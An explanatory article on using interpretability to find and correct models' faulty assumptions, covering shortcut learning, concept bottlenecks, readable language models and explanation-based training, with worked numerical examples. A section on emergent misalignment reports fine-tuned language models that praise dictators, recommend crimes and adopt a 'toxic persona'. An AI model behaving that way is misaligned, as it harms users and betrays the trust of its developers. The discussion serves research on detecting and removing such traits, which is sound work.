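# Interpretability for finding and correcting a model's faulty assumptions during training

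## What is a faulty assumption, and why does good test accuracy not reveal it?

Interpretability research tries to establish what a machine-learning model's output depends on and to describe it in terms a person can follow. Researchers call such a description an explanation. They use explanations to study how models work and to audit them before release. They can also use explanations during training to find and correct a model's faulty assumptions before anyone relies on the model.

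A model makes a faulty assumption when it relies on a pattern from its training data that doesn't hold where people use the model, or that they don't want it to rely on. Suppose a model recognises pneumonia by the style of lettering on an X-ray. Its answers are right as long as the lettering and the disease go together, so someone who looks only at the answers has no reason to suspect a problem.

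### What training settles and what it leaves open

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A large neural network has billions of them. To train a model, a developer supplies inputs with their correct answers and a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from those answers. The training algorithm, gradient descent, computes for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times.

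Low loss on the training examples proves little, since a model with enough weights can memorise them. Developers therefore test for memorisation by setting some examples aside, training on the rest and measuring accuracy on the held-out part. A model that does well on the held-out examples generalises, meaning that what it learned carries over to examples outside its training set. But the held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so any quirk in how people put that collection together is present in both. A model that relies on such a quirk instead of the rule its developers had in mind can therefore still score well on the held-out examples.

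A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a cue and the right answer that arises from how people collected the data. Many researchers call the cue a shortcut. The link can be perfect, in which case no example in the data separates the shortcut from the feature the model should use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy of the subject, criticises an earlier formal definition for leaving out these perfect correlations, which have a coefficient of exactly one.

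### An example with two cues

Take a model that has to tell from a chest X-ray whether a patient has a certain disease, and reduce each image to two numbers. The first, a, is the true cue, a sign in the lungs: +1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones. The second, b, records the style of the marker that technicians place at the edge of the image: +2 for the city hospital's style and −2 for the county clinic's. All the sick patients in the dataset came from the city hospital and all the healthy ones from the county clinic, so b = 2a throughout. The model computes

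score = w₁·a + w₂·b

and answers "sick" if the score is positive and "healthy" if it is negative.

Because b = 2a, the score on every training image is (w₁ + 2w₂)·a. Let the loss be half the squared distance between the score and 4a. The loss is then zero for any pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 4. The pair (4, 0) uses only the lungs, and the pair (0, 2) uses only the marker. The training data give no reason to prefer either pair, or any mixture of the two, over the others.

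Gradient descent still converges to one pair of weights. The gradient for a weight is the error multiplied by the input that the weight acts on. Since b is twice as large as a, w₂ moves twice as far as w₁ at every step, so a run that starts from zero keeps w₂ = 2w₁ throughout. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives weights of 0.4 and 0.8 and a score of 2a. The second gives 0.6 and 1.2 and a score of 3a, and the remaining error halves with each step. The weights converge to 0.8 and 1.6, where 5w₁ = 4. This pair has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit the data.

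The model is 100% accurate on the training images and on held-out images from the same two sites. Then a new hospital uses the model, and its marker styles are reversed, so b = −2a. The score becomes 0.8a − 3.2a = −2.4a, and every answer is wrong.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Sum of squares | Score in training | Score when b reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), lungs only | 16 | 4a | 4a |
| (0.8, 1.6), from gradient descent | 3.2 | 4a | −2.4a |
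| (0, 2), marker only | 4 | 4a | −4a |

A milder change would also reduce accuracy. If the marker style at the new hospital were unrelated to the disease, b would have the wrong sign for half the patients and accuracy would fall to chance (50%), even though the model gives the true cue a positive weight.

No held-out image from the original sites could have revealed this, but the weights do. From the values 0.8 and 1.6, a reader can work out that the marker supplies 3.2 of the 4 points in each training score. But the reader has to know from elsewhere that a is the lung sign and b is the marker. If they were swapped, the same weights would belong to a fairly sound model that kept answering correctly when the marker reversed.

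### The same problem in real data

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models the same way. The roughly 112,000 negative images came from one American hospital, and the 408 positive images came from figures in publications and other online sources, so any systematic difference between the two sources also separated positive from negative images. The models did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Simpler models did no better. The pattern was the same with a second dataset, in which the positive and negative images came from a single region of Spain.

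Testing a model at a new hospital catches many shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss those that exist in both places. If men make up more of the COVID-19 cases everywhere, a model that infers a patient's sex from the image gains accuracy everywhere, without using any evidence from the lungs. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, lists other examples, such as chest drains that served as a proxy for a collapsed lung and a dataset in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures with perfect accuracy.

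The problem shown in the table is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to a training pipeline that can return many models with equally strong held-out performance, and notes that developers often treat those models as interchangeable. Unlike a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, underspecification is a property of the whole procedure, including the final test, so cleaning the data may not remove it. According to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, behaviour after release can vary between training runs even when developers have dealt with the known problems. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) describes a recent example from materials analysis, in which two neural networks were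 trained on 250 X-ray diffraction patterns but only one network used the relevant physical signal.

### Why the shortcut so often wins

In the two-cue example the cues always agree, which is an extreme case. If one training image in twenty breaks the pattern, only the weights (4, 0) fit every image, and gradient descent eventually reaches them. But the part of the error that only the exceptions can correct shrinks about thirty times more slowly than the rest, so a developer who stops training when accuracy looks good may leave most of the model's reliance on the marker in place.

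The size of b caused the problem in the example, and experiments suggest that something similar happens in real networks. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how often it points to the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated datasets with two cues and varied both properties. When each cue was right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one that was easier to extract. If its advantage in availability was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. In one test, the cues were the colours of a circle and a square, and a standard image network relied more on whichever object covered more pixels. This may partly explain why image models so often rely on the background.

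Linear models, which like the two-cue model only weigh and add their inputs, came out nearly unbiased in these experiments, and Hermann and colleagues trace the bias to the nonlinear parts of a network. Their proof assumes that examples within a group differ very little from one another. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop that assumption and find the bias in linear networks as well. In the simplest case they treat, where the groups of examples lie in perpendicular directions, the direction of group k ends up with a weight of size

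πₖmₖ / (σ² + πₖmₖ²)

where πₖ is the group's share of the data, mₖ the distance of its centre from zero and σ² the average spread within groups. Put in mₖ = 1 and σ² = 0.1. A group with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.9, and a group with 10% gets 0.5. As the spread goes to zero, both weights go to 1 and the imbalance disappears. The formula describes the best possible fit to the data, so longer training would not remove this part of the bias, and neither would more data in the same proportions.

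### Faulty assumptions in language models

Language models pick up shortcuts of the same kind from text. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) took trained models with 1 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a smaller dataset of factual statements, in which each topic had its own sentence pattern. The models completed over 90% of the facts correctly when the pattern was familiar. When the researchers put the same facts into another topic's pattern, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points. Replacing key words in the familiar pattern with their opposites hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the models were relying heavily on the sentence pattern when they should have used the meaning.

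In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. They named the effect emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that misaligned answers made up 20% of the replies to eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues instead fine-tuned on the same code framed as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone cannot account for it.

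Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, interpret this as a spurious correlation. The insecure examples came from a model told to hide the vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would. Each example therefore combined a task, writing insecure code, with a persona, someone who conceals harm. The two always occurred together in the data, as a and b did, and fine-tuning strengthened both. The persona then appeared on every topic. Testing on more held-out coding tasks from the same source could not have shown the difference. The analogy with the X-ray model is loose in one respect, because that model reads the wrong part of its input, while the language model has acquired an unintended trait.

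*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a later paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on correct advice about the same subjects produced none. The teaching-material control has held up less well. In Nadaf's own runs on a model with 14 billion weights, the insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the original order. Misalignment was weak at that scale, so this result may be due more to the model than to the control, but the original contrast clearly does not appear in every experiment.

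The data need not look harmful either. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (*Knowingly Wrong*, 2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems. Misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% when the answers were slightly wrong to over 60% when they were the most absurd. After training, the model wrote the wrong answers but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment, but their evidence is largely correlational, and it is not obvious how their account fits with the one about personas.

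### Looking inside a network

Nobody can understand a network by reading billions of weights, as one can with the two weights 0.8 and 1.6, so researchers mostly look at activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. In the two-cue model, these are the products w₁·a and w₂·b. The model Nadaf studied has 5,120 activations at each of its 48 layers for every piece of a word.

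One can treat such a set of numbers as a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A concept direction is a direction in that space along which a concept, such as flattery or recklessness, is more or less present. To find one, Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious, and took the difference in activations.

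A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model's output depends on it.

Both tools require someone to name the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. People label these items, called SAE features, by reading the texts that activate them most. Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. One of them represented a "toxic persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made the same comparison in four open models and found that features for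 sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active.

Two interventions test whether such a feature affects the model's answers. Ablation removes a feature or direction from the computation. For example, deleting w₂·b from the two-cue model leaves a score of 0.8a, and the answers are right at every hospital. Steering adds or subtracts a concept direction in the activations to make the concept more or less present. Vetter and colleagues steered single features in well-behaved models and produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%. This is much better evidence that a feature has a causal role than a rise in its activity.

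Developers often follow ordinary fine-tuning with preference training, which uses pairs of responses, one marked preferred and the other rejected. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Any incidental difference between them, such as length or a flattering tone, can become a shortcut.

### Four steps and three moments

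To correct a faulty assumption, someone has to show what the model relies on, judge whether that reliance is a fault, fix it, and check that the fix worked.

DeGrave and colleagues examined their X-ray models with feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. High scores fell on the lungs, but also on the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark left and right. Recognizing the problem took medical knowledge, since radiologists do not routinely use those other regions to assess COVID-19. The researchers then swapped the letters between positive and negative images, and this shifted the predicted odds of disease more than swapping random patches of the same size. The same swap would serve as a check after a correction. The check requires test images in which the irrelevant cues no longer vary with the signs of disease, and the original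 held-out data lacked such images.

Developers also have to judge how much of a concept to remove. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that deleting a concept entirely can hurt a model that has legitimate uses for it, and that developers should only prevent fine-tuning from creating new reliance on it.

A developer can intervene at three moments. Before a run, they can change the data, for example by cropping out the marker or adding images in which it doesn't match the condition of the lungs. This requires knowing about the shortcut before there is a model to inspect. During a run, they can constrain the learning. Holding w₂ at zero sends w₁ to 4, but doing the same in a real network requires first finding the equivalent of w₂.

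Between training rounds, the developer can examine the model, decide what is wrong with it, and train it again. This lets the developer respond to what the model has actually learned, but it requires another training run, and the second round can introduce a fault of its own. Suppose the developer takes the two-cue model, with weights of 0.8 and 1.6, and fine-tunes it only on images from the new hospital, where the marker is reversed. The weights move to 2.08 and −0.96. The score at the new hospital is now the desired 4a, but the score at the original sites has dropped to 0.16a, which is barely positive, because the model now relies on the reversed marker. If the second round included images from all three sites, the weights would move to 4 and 0.

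## Can a model be built so that its assumptions can be read and edited?

In the two-cue X-ray model, anyone who knew what a and b stood for could see from the weights that the model relied on the marker, and could remove that reliance by setting w₂ to zero. This isn't possible in ordinary neural networks, so some researchers design models that handle harder tasks than this one but can still be read and edited in the same way.

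### Sums of curves, and the asthma case

A generalised additive model (GAM), which statisticians invented in the 1980s, replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Training fits the shape of each curve to the data. The risk of death might stay flat until age 65 and then climb, which a single weight can't express. Because each curve depends on one input, a person can plot it and see how much the model adds to the score at every value of that input. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana also describes a version with extra terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of inputs, which a reader can inspect as heat maps.

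The best-known application concerns pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a project on cost-effective health care trained models to estimate a pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Verma and Gill (2021) report an AUC of 0.86 for a neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) The project still rejected the neural network. In a separate study, a method that learns readable rules had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

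The rule was true of the data. As Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML*, doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner, and as a result of both, they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that produced the low risk. Testing the model on held-out patients could not have revealed the problem, because their doctors had treated them the same way.

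Caruana reasoned that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The team might have been able to remove it, but they could not know what other bad patterns the network contained that the rule learner had missed. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team therefore never deployed the network, although it was accurate on test data. They chose logistic regression, where a person could adjust the weight for asthma.

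In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues returned to pneumonia with a GAM that included pairwise terms. The dataset dates from 1989 and has 46 features, each with its own graph. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its graph has only two points, and the point for asthmatics was lower. A doctor could find this by going through the graphs and noticing one that contradicted medical knowledge, without suspecting asthma in advance.

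Editing the model means changing the graph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is the logarithm of the odds of death and that the asthma term is −0.4. If a patient's other terms imply a 10% risk, the model predicts 6.9% if they have asthma. Setting the asthma term to zero restores the prediction to 10%, and raising it to +0.3 gives 13%. The other curves stay the same, and the model doesn't need retraining.

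Knowing which value is right is harder. Measuring the risk of untreated asthmatics would require withholding treatment, which Caruana points out would be unethical, so the new value has to come from medical judgement. The edited model will also score worse on held-out data, because the asthmatics there did survive more often. Developers should make the edit after training, because if they delete the asthma column beforehand, the training algorithm can shift part of the effect to correlated inputs, where it is harder to recognise.

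GAM Changer, an editing tool that Caruana and others presented in 2022, lets physicians and data scientists drag, smooth or flatten part of a curve. It shows how an edit affects accuracy and which patients' predictions change. Physicians have used it on models of pneumonia and sepsis risk.

### Concept bottleneck models

A GAM is readable only if its inputs mean something to people. A curve for the brightness of one pixel tells a radiologist nothing. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, address this by first converting the image into named quantities. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines them as two functions in sequence. An encoder g maps the input x to concept scores c, and a head f maps those scores to a label y:

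x → c = g(x) → y = f(c)

For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label might be arthritis. Each training image needs correct answers for the concepts as well as for the diagnosis. Developers often train both functions together on

loss = label loss + λ · concept loss

where the concept loss measures how far the scores are from the correct concepts, and λ sets how much that matters. They can also train the encoder first, or train the two functions independently.

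Suppose the head computes −3 + 4·(spurs) + 2·(narrowing) and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function. An image shows both signs, but the encoder scores spurs at only 0.2 and narrowing at 0.9. The head computes −3 + 0.8 + 1.8 = −0.4, or a 40% probability of arthritis. If each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the label loss is 0.91 and the concept loss is 1.61 for spurs plus 0.11 for narrowing. A radiologist who can see the spurs replaces the 0.2 with 1, which raises the result to 2.8 and the probability to 94%.

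This correction fixes one answer and leaves the weights unchanged. To correct an assumption, a developer has to edit the head. If "portable scanner" were one of the concepts, with a weight of 1.5, the developer could set that weight to zero.

But the encoder is still an opaque network, and it might detect "bone spurs" from the lettering at the edge of the image. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) describes a 2021 study by Margeloiu and colleagues, who examined which image regions influenced such encoders and found that an encoder could predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. A model can therefore use a shortcut before the bottleneck without the concept scores revealing it.

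### When concept scores carry more than their names

Concept scores can also contain information that their names don't cover, which researchers call leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

The knee example shows why training can encourage this. Suppose two patients have no bone spurs, but one has arthritis. The encoder gives spurs a score of 0.30 for the sick patient and 0.05 for the healthy one, and the head now computes 20·(spurs) − 3.5, which gives +2.5 and −2.5. Both diagnoses are right, although a reader would take both scores to mean "no spurs". Raising the sick patient's score from 0.05 to 0.30 adds 0.31 to the concept loss but lowers the label loss by 2.5, so training tends to produce the higher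 score unless λ is large.

If a radiologist corrects the 0.30 to its true value of 0, the result falls to −3.5 and a correct diagnosis becomes wrong. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that a human correction like this supplies only the intended information and erases whatever else the score contained.

Good accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, so researchers measure it separately. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures it as the extra information about the label that the predicted concepts carry compared with the true concepts. In one training run per design, the excess was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, and 0.108, the highest value, for a probabilistic design. An energy-based design had almost none (0.002), but only because it predicts the label from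 the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage value therefore doesn't prove that the concepts explain the answer.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers shuffled the concepts. If a model relies on the concepts' meaning, its accuracy should then drop to chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes. An older design that gets its concept scores from a ready-made image-and-text model leaked strongly, because its head picked up class information from the exact values of the scores. The researchers' new design showed no sign of leakage.

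One remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no before passing it to the head. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls such models hard concept bottlenecks. In the knee example, 0.30 and 0.05 both become 0, which stops the leak, but the model can no longer tell the two patients apart.

Espinosa Zarlenga uses this kind of loss to defend leakage. Developers can rarely list every concept a task requires, and a model without a concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles. On a dataset of bird photographs, designs that limited leakage lost more accuracy when concepts were missing. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, and that human corrections can remain effective if developers also train the model to answer well when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones.

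This is a good reply to the complaint that leakage spoils corrections, but it is less reassuring for anyone looking for faulty assumptions, because the leaked information could as easily be the hospital's marker as an unlisted sign of disease. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate but regards them as a general problem of neural networks.

### A language model built to be read

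In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights and a concept layer. It generates text by filling in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas most language models write one token at a time from left to right. All the measurements below come from Guide Labs.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a module between the main network and its final layer. It splits the activations h at each position into three parts:

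h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of concept directions for 33,732 known concepts, u is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model forms during training, and ε is the remainder. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of a candidate word y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y holds the final layer's weights for that word. Each concept thus makes a separate contribution. If a concept for tenancy law has an activation of 0.8, and its direction adds 2.5 to the score of "landlord" at full activation, it contributes 2.0. Deleting that term lowers the score by exactly 2.0.

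The known concepts come from Atlas, an automated pipeline. A language model tagged millions of documents, the team grouped the tags into concepts, and a smaller model labelled the training text. To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most typical of each concept and asked them to rate how well various names fitted. In this comparison, which covered only 34 concepts, Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other people. In an earlier phase with 100 concepts, participants found a clearly recognisable concept in the word list 55% of the time.

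Since ε is whatever k and u leave over, the three parts in the equation for h add up to h even if the concepts are meaningless. The important quantity is the share of each score that the concepts supply. The training losses push the model to reconstruct h from its concepts, and after the second stage of training k and u together supplied about 88% of the total size of the contributions. But this figure combines the known concepts with those the model formed itself, which people have to interpret after training, so it doesn't show how much of the output depends on concepts that had names from the start.

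The remainder also matters more in some tests than in others. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without it, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, was about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept it.

An early web forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the concern that such a model could appear readable even if its named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The linear final layer partly addresses this, since every concept with a nonzero contribution changes the scores. But it doesn't ensure that a concept's name is right. Madsen and colleagues themselves give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender, which would make its label incomplete even though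 its contribution was numerically correct. The module also doesn't show how the main network arrived at a concept's activation, which is the same gap as in a bottleneck's encoder. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary for general readers, accordingly calls the model "not a fully transparent model".

Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages related to an output. The release post describes these passages as the data that led to the output, but Madsen and colleagues claim only that they are similar. They did not estimate what would change if the model had never trained on them.

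Editing the model was harder than reading it. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model towards them, so they added short training phases to teach the model to respond to steering. A language model then graded the outputs for 72 concepts from 0 to 2. Steering averaged 1.25 for the presence of the concept and 1.06 for the quality of the text. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59 on the earlier version of the model, so prompting gave a weaker effect but much better text.

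Suppressing concepts had a larger practical effect. In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a person identifies the concepts behind a harmful output and suppresses them. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo 2024, updated by the company's chief executive in March 2026) reports that this cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples. The user starts from the harmful text. None of these measurements tests whether someone could find an unsuspected spurious correlation by reading the concepts.

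### Does readability cost accuracy?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. She holds that interpretable models can be equally accurate, though the evidence for this depends on the type of data.

The case for readable models is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as medical records. Simple readable models often lose accuracy there, as logistic regression did on pneumonia data, but generalized additive models (GAMs) recover much of the loss. Caruana's University of Cambridge talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning Models for HealthCare*, describes them as "often as accurate as full complexity models". Underspecification is a reason to expect this, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them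 may be readable. There will still be exceptions where GAMs are less accurate, because a sum of one- and two-variable terms cannot represent an effect that appears only when three conditions coincide.

The loss of accuracy is clearer with images. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that even bottlenecks with automatically generated concepts tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which suggests that the concepts miss useful information in the image. Developers can recover accuracy by letting some of that information leak through the bottleneck or by giving the head a second input from outside it, but the concepts then explain less of the answer.

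For language, there are plausible arguments on both sides. hisku explains in *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* that networks save space by storing many concepts in overlapping directions, so forcing the concepts apart could make a model less capable. But the concepts that help a model predict text may largely be the ones people already use.

Guide Labs tested this by training the same kinds of network with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module makes a network slightly worse, and that this effect doesn't grow with scale. The module makes up about 89% of the weights in a network of 10 million but 4% in Steerling-8B. Their comparison with other models is less conclusive. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent, and the sets of benchmarks differ before and after instruction tuning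 (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions).

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
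| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs emphasises that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the others' average before instruction tuning, despite using less compute. LLaDA is probably the fairest comparison, since it also generates text by filling in blanks, and it leads Steerling-8B by 10 points before instruction tuning and 21 afterwards. Readability may not account for all of that gap. Steerling-8B used less compute, and Madsen and colleagues also masked too much of the text late in training and included too little mathematics and code. A second round of training only partly made up for these problems. They infer from their scaling results that a readable frontier model is feasible, but they have not trained one with more than 8 billion weights.

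## Can people correct a model by correcting its explanations?

A developer can edit a generalised additive model because each of its curves is visible. An ordinary neural network has no such curves to edit, but a feature attribution can show which parts of an input an answer depended on, and a person can object if any of them are irrelevant. Explanatory interactive learning uses these objections for training. The model gives a prediction with an explanation, a person corrects either one, and the developer retrains the model with the correction.

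The approach began as explanatory debugging. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) tested it with an email sorter called EluciDebug, which showed users the words behind each decision and let them add or remove words, or drag a bar to make a word count for more. The sorter used a simple classifier based on word frequencies, so dragging a bar directly changed a number in the model.

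Seventy-seven people spent half an hour teaching the program to tell hockey messages from baseball messages, starting from ten labelled messages. Those who could correct the explanations labelled 47 messages on average and reached an F1 score of 0.85. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and its maximum is 1.) Those who could only label messages labelled 182 and reached 0.77. But correcting explanations was most useful when labels were scarce. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on all the words in the labelled messages instead of a short list, the label-only group, which had more labels, scored higher, by 0.94 to 0.87.

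In a deep network no single number stands for "hockey", so a correction has to reach the weights through training.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the loss. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. A person marks irrelevant inputs in a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if input d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

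L = answers + λ₁ · reasons + λ₂ · size

answers = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ

reasons = Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

size = Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual loss. yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class, so the term is small when the model gives the correct classes high probability. The second term squares the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to each input the person marked, so it grows when the model is sensitive to those inputs. Unmarked inputs add nothing. The third term keeps the weights θ small, as is common. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms matter.

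Training could also reward large gradients on the relevant inputs. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a model's gradients can be small everywhere when its predictions are confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant inputs should be.

The two-cue X-ray model shows what the penalty does. That model outputs a score instead of probabilities, so take the gradient of the score, which for the marker b is simply w₂. If a radiologist marks b as irrelevant in every image, the loss per image becomes

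½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 4)² + λ₁w₂²

Many pairs of weights make the first part zero, but only (4, 0) makes both parts zero. With λ₁ = 1 and the same step size as before, the marker's weight rises to about 1.1 in the first three steps, because raising it is still the quickest way to reduce the error. It then shrinks, and after 100 steps the weights are 3.83 and 0.06. The training images still contain no exception to the pattern, so all the information that separates the two cues comes from the radiologist.

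λ₁ is hard to choose because developers usually pick such constants by accuracy on held-out data, which here may have the same fault as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

Their main test, Decoy MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An uncorrected network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, which is what the same network achieves on ordinary digits.

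A person may not have to mark every example. In a task where either of two rules could perfectly classify tiny coloured images, researchers needed marks on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, to move the network from one rule to the other. When they included marked examples in every training batch, 50 were enough.

### When nobody has drawn a mask

Ross and colleagues also propose a procedure for people who don't know what to mark. It trains a model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains a second model under that penalty, and repeats until the new model is no longer accurate. An expert then compares the models.

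In the two-cue example, the first model has weights of 0.8 for the lungs and 1.6 for the marker. The procedure then penalizes every input whose gradient is at least 67% of the largest, here only the marker, and the second model has weights of 4 for the lungs and 0 for the marker. In the third round both inputs are penalized, and no model can fit the data well. The expert is left with two accurate models, one that relies mostly on the marker and one that relies on the lungs, and has to know enough medicine to choose between them. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored the baseline accuracy, although some later models went back to using the squares.

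This procedure is useful for exposing alternatives, but it works best when the shortcut and the true cue are in different inputs and one clearly dominates. If the first model had given the lungs and the marker similar weights, the procedure would have marked both.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) raises the broader objection that penalizing a model for wrong reasons doesn't guarantee that it learns the right ones. In the X-ray example, a third cue, such as the brightness of the image border, could also equal 2a in training. If the radiologist flags the marker but overlooks the border, the marker's weight goes to zero, and gradient descent gives the lungs a weight of 0.8 and the border 1.6. The model is as unreliable as before, because it now relies on the border instead of the marker.

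The same paper argues that stating the right reasons is easier than listing every wrong one, and that developers who know of a spurious correlation should remove it from the data instead. This is sensible advice for a marker at the edge of an X-ray. Ross and colleagues would reply that the regions people mark are often imprecise, so deleting everything inside them can destroy useful information, while a penalty only discourages the model from using it. The evidence is mixed on whether it works better to mark the spurious cues or the decisive features. Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, cites a 2022 study by Hagos and colleagues in which marking the spurious cues gave better results.

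### Turning corrections into examples

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) change the training data without changing the loss. Their method, CAIPI, starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, then repeats five steps.

1. The algorithm picks an example from the pool whose label should be informative, typically one the model is unsure about.
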